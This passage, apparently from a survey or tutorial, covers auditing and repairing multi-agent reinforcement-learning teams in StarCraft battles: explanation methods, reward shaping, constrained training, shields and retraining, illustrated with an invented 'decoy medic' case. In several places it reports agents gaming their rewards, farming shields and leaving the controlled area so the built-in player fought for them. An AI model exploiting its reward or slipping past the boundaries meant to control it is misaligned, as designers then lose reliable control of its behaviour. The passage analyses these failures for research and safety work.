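The low Confidence while the tanks wandered suggests that the agent was undecided, although an observer might assume that the tanks were patrolling. Sequeira and colleagues conclude that the agent had not learned what to do with them. This is plausible, but Confidence can also be low because the choice makes little difference. When Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IXDRL*, applied the same measures to a hopping robot, its Confidence was lowest in mid-air, where moving its foot has little effect. The choice may also matter little for tanks that can't get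 past an obstacle. A tester could check this by ordering the tanks to attack from the states in which they wander and seeing whether the army wins more often.

Grouping episodes can also hide a rare one. The best-scoring solution had eight groups, but one contained a single episode, so Sequeira and colleagues analysed the next-best solution. That choice makes sense for describing typical behaviour, but an auditor should probably start with the episode that resembled no other. The researchers did keep a group of three episodes, in which all the Marines died after the army had gained its Banshees.

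Averaging can hide short diversions as well. For the video game Breakout, Sequeira and Gervasio averaged each measure over the whole episode before grouping the episodes. If Confidence fell by one point for five steps of a 160-step episode, its average would fall by only 0.03.

Both studies avoid this problem by also looking for individual steps at which a measure is far outside its usual range. In one episode, Confidence in using the Banshees dropped suddenly around step 85. The replay showed that the aircraft had stopped attacking the command centre and turned away, while the army's ground units had started to fight enemy Marauders. The researchers say the Banshees, which usually attack alone, had to help the ground units.

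This is a role diversion in the sense that the aircraft left the job they do in most episodes. The researchers say it may be rare and warn that it could lead the army to lose its ground units. They saw similar scenes in other episodes with very low Confidence, but they don't report how many.

The claim that the Banshees had to help is stronger than the evidence. The researchers trained a second model to predict Confidence from 529 features of the battle and calculated how much each feature contributed to the prediction. This identifies what usually accompanies low Confidence, but it doesn't show what made the aircraft turn. To test the explanation, somebody could restart the battle just before step 85, hold the ground units back, and see whether the Banshees still turned.

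The search also succeeded only because the agent was unsure. If a medic has learned the decoy tactic well, it may fly ahead with a probability of 0.98, and its Confidence will be as high as when it heals with the same probability. The Q-value gap, which Gross and colleagues also use to explain failures, has the same weakness. *IXDRL* adds a measure called Familiarity, which falls when several learned models of the environment make different predictions. Familiarity might flag a rare state even if the policy is certain, but the StarCraft agent had no such models, so the researchers could calculate it only for the hopping robot.

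### Formulas that allow exceptions

*A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues, 2022) uses logical formulas to describe behaviour in the same StarCraft task. Its method, strategy inference, first groups the episodes by the situations that occurred and the patterns of orders, then fills in templates such as "at some point condition C holds, and over the next d steps the agent does A at least a share r of the time". The orders in these formulas are specific to a unit type, so a formula can describe what the Banshees do without including the tanks.

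The program prefers formulas that fit the trained agent much better than an agent that acts at random. If a formula holds in a share p of the trained agent's episodes and a share q of the random agent's, and p is at least q, its score is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

A common tactic that holds in 90% of trained episodes (p = 0.9) and 10% of random episodes (q = 0.1) scores 1.76. Suppose the formula "when the soldiers are badly hurt, the medic moves ahead of them" holds in one trained episode in 500 and one random episode in 10,000. It would score about 0.004 and so be near the bottom of the list.

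If the grouping has already put the rare episodes together, however, p is close to 1 within that group and the score is about 9.2, which would put the formula near the top. Whether strategy inference reveals the diversion therefore depends mainly on the grouping step.

The share r can hide a diversion within an episode. Sequeira and colleagues introduced r because a strict formula fails even if the agent does something 95 per cent of the time. With r at 0.95, the formula "the medic stays behind the soldiers" would still hold in a 100-step battle in which the medic spent five steps in front. An auditor can treat such a formula as a description of the medic's usual role and list every step at which it is false, which would include those five.

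### Asking about a particular situation

Query methods let the auditor choose what to explain. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) describes a method that generates short answers to questions about a trained team, such as when the units do a task or why they don't do it in a given situation.

An auditor might ask, "When does the medic enter enemy range?" The program could collect the recorded states in which the medic does this and look for conditions that separate them from the other states. If all of them have badly hurt soldiers and an enemy close by, the program would report those two conditions. This can still work when the behaviour is rare, because the program describes the few unusual states and uses the thousands of ordinary ones only for comparison.

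The program might still wrongly answer "never" if the recordings don't include the behaviour, which is likely with 100 recorded episodes and a one-in-500 diversion. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023), by the same researchers, allows questions about sequences of tasks. They check the answers by probabilistic model checking, with formulas related to PCTL. If a sequence appears impossible, their program runs the policy again to look for it before giving a final answer.

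The auditor also has to know what to ask. "When does the medic heal?" would get a sensible answer with no hint that the medic sometimes does something else. "Why doesn't the medic heal here?" is a better question, but to ask it the auditor first needs a state in which the medic has stopped healing. A search that scores the medic's position, like the one described earlier, could find such states.

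### Did people find faults?

The methods differ in what they need as well as in what they keep:

| Method | Input | A rare act by one unit | Unit types | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEASE | Joint actions and battle results | The filter removes it when M = 2 | Treats all units as alike | 31 people rated the explanations |
| SAT-RTS | States, team scripts and returns | An unusual state keeps its cluster, but a rare action sequence gets no label | Ignores them when comparing states | No user study |
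| Interestingness analysis | Episodes, action probabilities and value estimates | Visible if a measure is unusual at that step | Calculates Confidence for each type | An earlier study with video clips, but none with the StarCraft agent |
| Strategy inference | Episodes of the trained agent and a random one | Low score unless the rare episodes form their own group | Has separate orders for each type | The method's test uses agents, including an expert with known rules |
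| Query methods | Recorded behaviour and a question | Visible if it is in the recordings and somebody asks | A question can name the unit | Better user performance and satisfaction |

In Wai and colleagues' study, 31 people each watched ten tank battles, first without explanations and then with them. They rated six statements from 1 to 5, including that the explanation was accurate and that they could trust it. The median scores for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction were between 3.8 and 4.0. Participants could judge whether an explanation fitted the battle they had just watched, but not whether it left out something that happened in other battles. They might rate an explanation that omitted the medic's diversion just as highly, and people might then trust the team more than they should.

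Boggess and colleagues measured people's performance as well as their opinions, and in both studies explanations significantly improved performance and satisfaction. This is better evidence than opinion alone that explanations help people understand a team, but understanding a team's usual behaviour is easier than noticing a rare fault that nobody has mentioned.

The earlier interestingness study, from 2020, came closer to testing whether people notice weaknesses. Sequeira and Gervasio report that people watched short clips of agents with different abilities and limitations, and that some measures selected more informative clips than others. But the study's system worked only with agents that stored their values in tables, so the result may not apply to a team of neural networks.

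A more direct test would start with a team whose medic reliably flies ahead in one rare configuration. All participants would watch replays for the same amount of time, but only half would also get an explanation of the team's tactics. The researchers would then count how many people in each group found the medic's behaviour and how many reported faults that weren't there.

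## Do new rewards, constraints or retraining remove the problem?

Once a search has found the decoy medic and repeated runs have confirmed it, the designers can change the reward, train the team under a limit on violations, block the forbidden move while the team acts, or retrain on the configurations in which the team failed. Any of these may work, but each can also leave the behaviour in place or introduce a new fault.

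### Paying for healing

A designer might try to keep the medic at its job by paying the team for every point of health it restores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the medic restores 60 points of health in an ordinary battle and the team's expected return is 330. The soldiers could instead leave the last enemy alive for a while, let it wound them, and have the medic heal them again and again. The medic then restores 500 points of health, but the chance of winning falls from 0.90 to 0.80, which costs the team 20 points. If the designers pay x for each point healed, the expected returns are

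330 + 60x for ordinary play and 310 + 500x for the delay.

The delay is worth more points than ordinary play when x exceeds 20/440, or about 0.05. If x is 0.5, the delay is worth 560 points and ordinary play 360. The medic heals from behind the soldiers throughout, so checking its position would reveal nothing wrong.

The designers can remove this incentive by also deducting x for every point of health the soldiers lose, so that a wound and its healing cancel out. This is close to a method called *potential-based shaping*, which adds

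F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward at each step. Φ can be any function of the state, such as x times the soldiers' total health. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), no policy can raise its return from these additions by going round in a loop, because from a given starting state they change every policy's return by the same constant.

For the same reason, potential-based shaping can't remove the decoy behaviour. If every return changes by the same amount, flying ahead keeps its 17-point advantage over healing from behind. Shaping might help a medic that is slow to heal learn to do so sooner, but it doesn't close a specification gap.

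Shaping also leaves units able to settle on a poor joint policy. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that shaping does not change a game's Nash equilibria, which are the joint policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. In the payoff table from the first section, both units choosing A is an equilibrium, even though the team would get more if both chose B. It is still an equilibrium after shaping.

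### Penalising losses

A penalty for the medic's death can change which behaviour is best, but in the harder of the two battles described earlier, it has to exceed about 53 points to do so. Suppose that in another battle a soldier is badly hurt and under fire, and that healing it adds 12 points to the expected return but raises the medic's chance of dying by 0.3. With a penalty of 55 points, the added risk subtracts 0.3 × 55 = 16.5 points, which is more than healing adds, so the medic leaves the soldier to die. Healing raises the expected return overall only if the penalty is below 12/0.3 = 40 points, so no single penalty both prevents the decoy in the first battle and keeps the medic healing in the second.

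Penalties can also make learning harder. *UNeVEn* reports that value decomposition networks and QMIX solve nearly all SMAC maps when the reward ignores the team's own losses or counts them half as much as the enemy's. When both sides' losses count equally, some maps become very hard for both methods.

This probably happens because a unit learns the value of an attack while its teammates are still exploring. Suppose an attack gains 10 points if a teammate joins in and loses 10p points if nobody does, where p is the weight on the team's own losses. If a teammate joins 40 per cent of the time, the attack is worth 4 − 6p points on average. That is 1 point when p is 0.5 and −2 points when p is 1. When p is 1, each unit therefore learns not to attack, although attacking together would be best for the team.

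SMAC's designers repaired their environment more than once. *AI Finds A Way* describes how, after they patched the shield trick, trained teams ran outside the area where the learned policies had control. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over and fought the battle for them. The designers changed the boundary code to stop this.

The order of these events is uncertain because Jakob Foerster, who contributed the account, places the escape in the first experiments without reward shaping. Rewarding only results removes the incentive to farm shields, but his version suggests that it still left the team a way to avoid fighting. The shield patch may not have been complete, since Zawalski and colleagues saw the trick again in 2021.

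### A limit on average cost

Instead of guessing a penalty, designers can set a limit and let training find the penalty that enforces it. They define a cost, such as 1 for every episode in which the medic breaks its rule, and a budget d. If J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π and J_C(π) its expected cost per episode, the aim is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Many algorithms use the Lagrangian form of this problem:

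max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R(π) − λ[J_C(π) − d].

The multiplier λ sets how heavily violations are penalised. It rises when the average cost is over budget and falls when the cost is under budget. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) extended this approach to teams with the MAPPO-Lagrangian algorithm. In *SafeDiSTL* (2026), the whole team shares one cost and one budget. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives each unit its own multiplier and adjusts it after every training episode.

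As in model checking, an average over all starts can hide a rare failure. If the medic always breaks its rule in a starting configuration that occurs in 0.2 per cent of episodes, a budget of 1 per cent is never exceeded, so the multiplier falls to zero and the constraint stops penalising the violations.

Under a tighter violation budget, a policy can still break the rule every time in some situations. Suppose there are two rare kinds of battle, each making up 0.2 per cent of episodes. Flying ahead breaks the rule but gains 17 points in the easier kind and 45 in the harder kind. With a budget of 0.002 violations per episode, the best policy flies ahead in every harder battle, where it gains more, and in none of the easier ones. This is half as many violations as it would commit without a budget. Any multiplier between 17 and 45 produces the same policy.

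In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks, each with a single simulated robot and a cost budget of 25. The worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. But eight of the nine listed results also exceeded the budget on average, so those algorithms had failed at their stated aim too. The one result that was safe on average had a mean cost of 19 and a worst-tenth cost of 139. Its return was 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best algorithms.

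Designers can put the limit on the worst tenth of episodes instead. When Tetteh and Fleming tried this and other stricter constraints in a navigation task crowded with hazards, the return collapsed before the worst episodes became safe. In two simulated running tasks, several methods made the worst episodes safe and kept a high return. Tetteh and Fleming think the result depends on whether a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. The medic's team probably can, since healing from behind earns 330 points, not far below the 347 for the decoy strategy.

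But a tail limit adds little when the cost is only 0 or 1. If the medic breaks its rule in 0.2 per cent of episodes, all of those episodes are in the worst tenth, whose average cost is 0.002/0.1 = 0.02. Limiting that average to 0.01 is the same as limiting the overall rate to 0.1 per cent, so the medic could still fly ahead in half of the rare battles. A separate limit for each group of configurations would prevent this if training includes enough episodes from every group. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the shortage of examples by replaying rare, extreme ones more often during training, and reports fewer violations than methods that limit the average.

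Constrained training has its own problems. *TRIDENT* (2026) points out that multipliers oscillate before they settle, and that policies routinely take unsafe actions in the meantime. Those actions hardly matter in a simulator but would matter on real robots. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that MAPPO-Lagrangian doesn't guarantee that the final policy obeys a hard limit.

When two units must cooperate to avoid a violation, a larger penalty also gives them no information about how to do so. *Co2PO* (2026) argues that safety failures in teams often come from poor timing or awareness, and that heavy penalties make learning brittle. Its units share their positions, their intentions and a signal that they will give way. It reports policies that stayed within their safety limits when tested on cooperative benchmarks.

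### Blocking the action

A *shield* is a program that removes unsafe actions from a policy's choices before it acts. It has to look further ahead than one step, because a move can be harmless in itself and still lead to a position where every next move breaks the rule. To compute a shield, designers need a model of which states can follow each action, including anything the enemy might do. The model doesn't need probabilities. The computation goes as follows:

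1. Mark every state that breaks the rule as unsafe.
2. In each remaining state, cross out every action that could lead to an unsafe state.
3. Mark any state with no actions left as unsafe too.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The shield allows the actions that remain. If the model is right and the episode starts in a safe state, the policy can't break the rule, even in rare configurations. This guarantee is much stronger than a limit on average cost can give.

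A shield can enforce some rules but not others. It can keep the medic from moving into enemy range, because the medic can always stay where it is. No shield could enforce "the medic must never die" against an enemy that can catch the medic anywhere.

For a team, one central shield could check the joint action, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and the units would have to communicate constantly. Giving each unit its own shield avoids both problems but can be too strict. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example that fits a team with two medics, at least one of which must stay with the soldiers. A central shield forbids only the case where both leave, but if each medic's shield allows only what is safe whatever the other does, neither can ever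 leave.

The proposed solution is a contract that lets one unit's shield rely on what another unit's shield guarantees. If the second medic's shield always makes the second medic stay, the first medic's shield can let the first medic go. The program checks all the guarantees together before it allows any unit to rely on them. During training, it tries different approved contracts to find the one that earns the most reward.

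Sometimes separate shields can't exist unless each can rely on guarantees from the others. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) describes a line of ten cars in which each car must keep a safe distance from the one in front. A car can't stop the car behind from hitting it, and once a crash has halted it, it can no longer control the distance ahead. Its shield becomes possible if it can be designed on the assumption that the car behind won't hit it, which that car's own shield guarantees. In the paper's two case studies, using such guarantees cut the computing time from hours to seconds.

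When a unit has a limited view, the method in *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) allows only actions that are safe in every state the unit might be in. A medic that can't tell whether an enemy is to the left or the right may therefore have to stay still.

A shield also leaves the policy's estimates unchanged. For example, the medic's policy might estimate the value of flying ahead at 347, stopping at 325 and healing at 322. If the shield blocks flying ahead, the medic stops, and the soldiers get neither a decoy nor a healer. Training with the shield in place can correct this, and Brorholt and colleagues found that it produced much better policies for the same amount of training.

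### Retraining on the failures

Retraining on the configurations in which the medic flies ahead won't help if the reward stays the same, because flying ahead yields a higher return there. Retraining can fix failures that lower the return, such as those that follow a teammate's crash.

Zhao and colleagues published an early example in 2022. In their coach-assisted method, a "coach" program chooses the probability α that each unit crashes in the next episode. It raises α if the team's performance e reaches a threshold β and lowers it otherwise:

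α ← α + ρ(I − α), where I is 1 if e ≥ β and 0 if not.

When ρ is 0.003, a pass raises the crash rate α from 0.05 to about 0.0529, and a failure lowers it to about 0.0499. The coach also discards draws in which more than nα of the n units crash, because these may be too hard to learn from. Taken literally, this rule would allow no crashes in a team of eight until α reached 0.125, so the program presumably rounds the limit up.

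The table compares ordinary QMIX teams with coached ones. The last two columns use the same rough estimate as the earlier section on crashes.

| Team and its enemy | Win rate at 10% crash rate | Estimate, no crash | Estimate, any crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 56.9 → 79.2 | 68 → 90 | 26 → 51 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against the same | 43.6 → 51.7 | 92 → 94 | 7 → 20 |
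| 8 Marines against 5 Zealots | 71.6 → 81.1 | 98 → 96 | 52 → 70 |
| 8 Stalkers against 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots | 68.6 → 71.3 | 92 → 97 | 51 → 52 |

Coaching seems to have helped the Marines cope with crashes without making them much worse in ordinary battles. The three Stalkers improved about as much in battles without a crash as in battles with one, so better training in general may explain much of their gain. The eight Stalkers hardly improved when a unit crashed, although their results varied a lot between runs.

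Performance also depended on the settings β and ρ, which Zhao and colleagues picked by trying several values. They published results for seven combinations in the three-Stalker battle. At a 10 per cent crash rate, all seven beat the ordinary team, but only two beat a simpler method that kept the crash rate at 10 per cent throughout training. A badly chosen fixed rate could do harm, as when training the Marines with a constant 1 per cent crash rate lowered their win rate from 94.1 to 86.9 per cent in tests at that rate. These teams trained with crashes from the start, so the results are only indirect evidence about repairing a finished team.

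Newer methods train teams against an adversary that looks for harmful disruptions. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that teams trained to withstand an attack on one unit still failed when the attacker next disrupted the teammates that came to help. For example, the attacker could disrupt a soldier and then the medic that moves to heal it. The paper adds such attacks to training.

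Adversarial training can also teach the wrong behaviour. In a cooperative game, the adversary, a program rewarded when the team does badly, can make a unit work against its own team. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) calls this problem self-sabotage and reports that several research groups encountered it when they extended adversarial training to cooperative teams.

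### Checking the repair

The simplest check is to rerun the configurations in which the team failed. Before the repair, the medic flew ahead and died in 380 of 400 battles in the dangerous group. If this happens in none of 400 new battles, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the rate in this group is now below about 0.75 per cent.

*FailPoint-X* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies retrained on human corrections, includes a careful version of this test. Each policy resumes from the middle of a recorded failure that the researchers kept out of training. The program checks that it has restored the simulator exactly and runs each policy three times from each point, with the same random seeds across policies. A separate test measures whether the retrained policy does worse than the original on ordinary tasks. One weakness is that the researchers chose the main time limit for this second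 test after seeing some of its results, but they also report results at a limit set in advance.

For the medic's team, testers should also replay each battle from its start. A repaired team may never reach the middle of the old failure, and if the replay started there, units with memory would lack the observations that led up to it.

The withheld configurations should differ in kind from those used for retraining. If testers split 400 similar battles at random, the withheld half will be nearly identical to the rest. They could instead retrain on battles where the enemy comes from the east and withhold those where it comes from the north. They also need to search for failures again, because the repaired policy may fail in situations where the old one didn't, as the self-driving car in Xu and colleagues' study did.

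Finally, testers should compare what each unit type does before and after. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends reporting the types of failure and how often each occurs, so that others can see how they change. These invented results show what a high penalty for the medic's death might do:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medic flies ahead, original configurations | 95% | 0% |
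| Medic flies ahead, withheld configurations | 93% | 30% |
| Health restored per ordinary battle | 60 | 35 |
| Battles in which a soldier acts as decoy | 2% | 15% |
| Win rate in ordinary battles | 95% | 94% |

This repair stops the medic from flying ahead in the original configurations, but it still does so in nearly a third of the similar battles that were withheld. Rerunning only the original configurations would have missed this. The fall in healing suggests that the medic has also become too cautious. The team has started to use soldiers as decoys, which the designers may or may not accept.

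Some of these changes could have happened without the penalty, since two training runs with identical settings can produce different behaviour. Testers can check by retraining several copies of the old team for the same number of steps, half with the new reward and half with the old one, and comparing the two groups.
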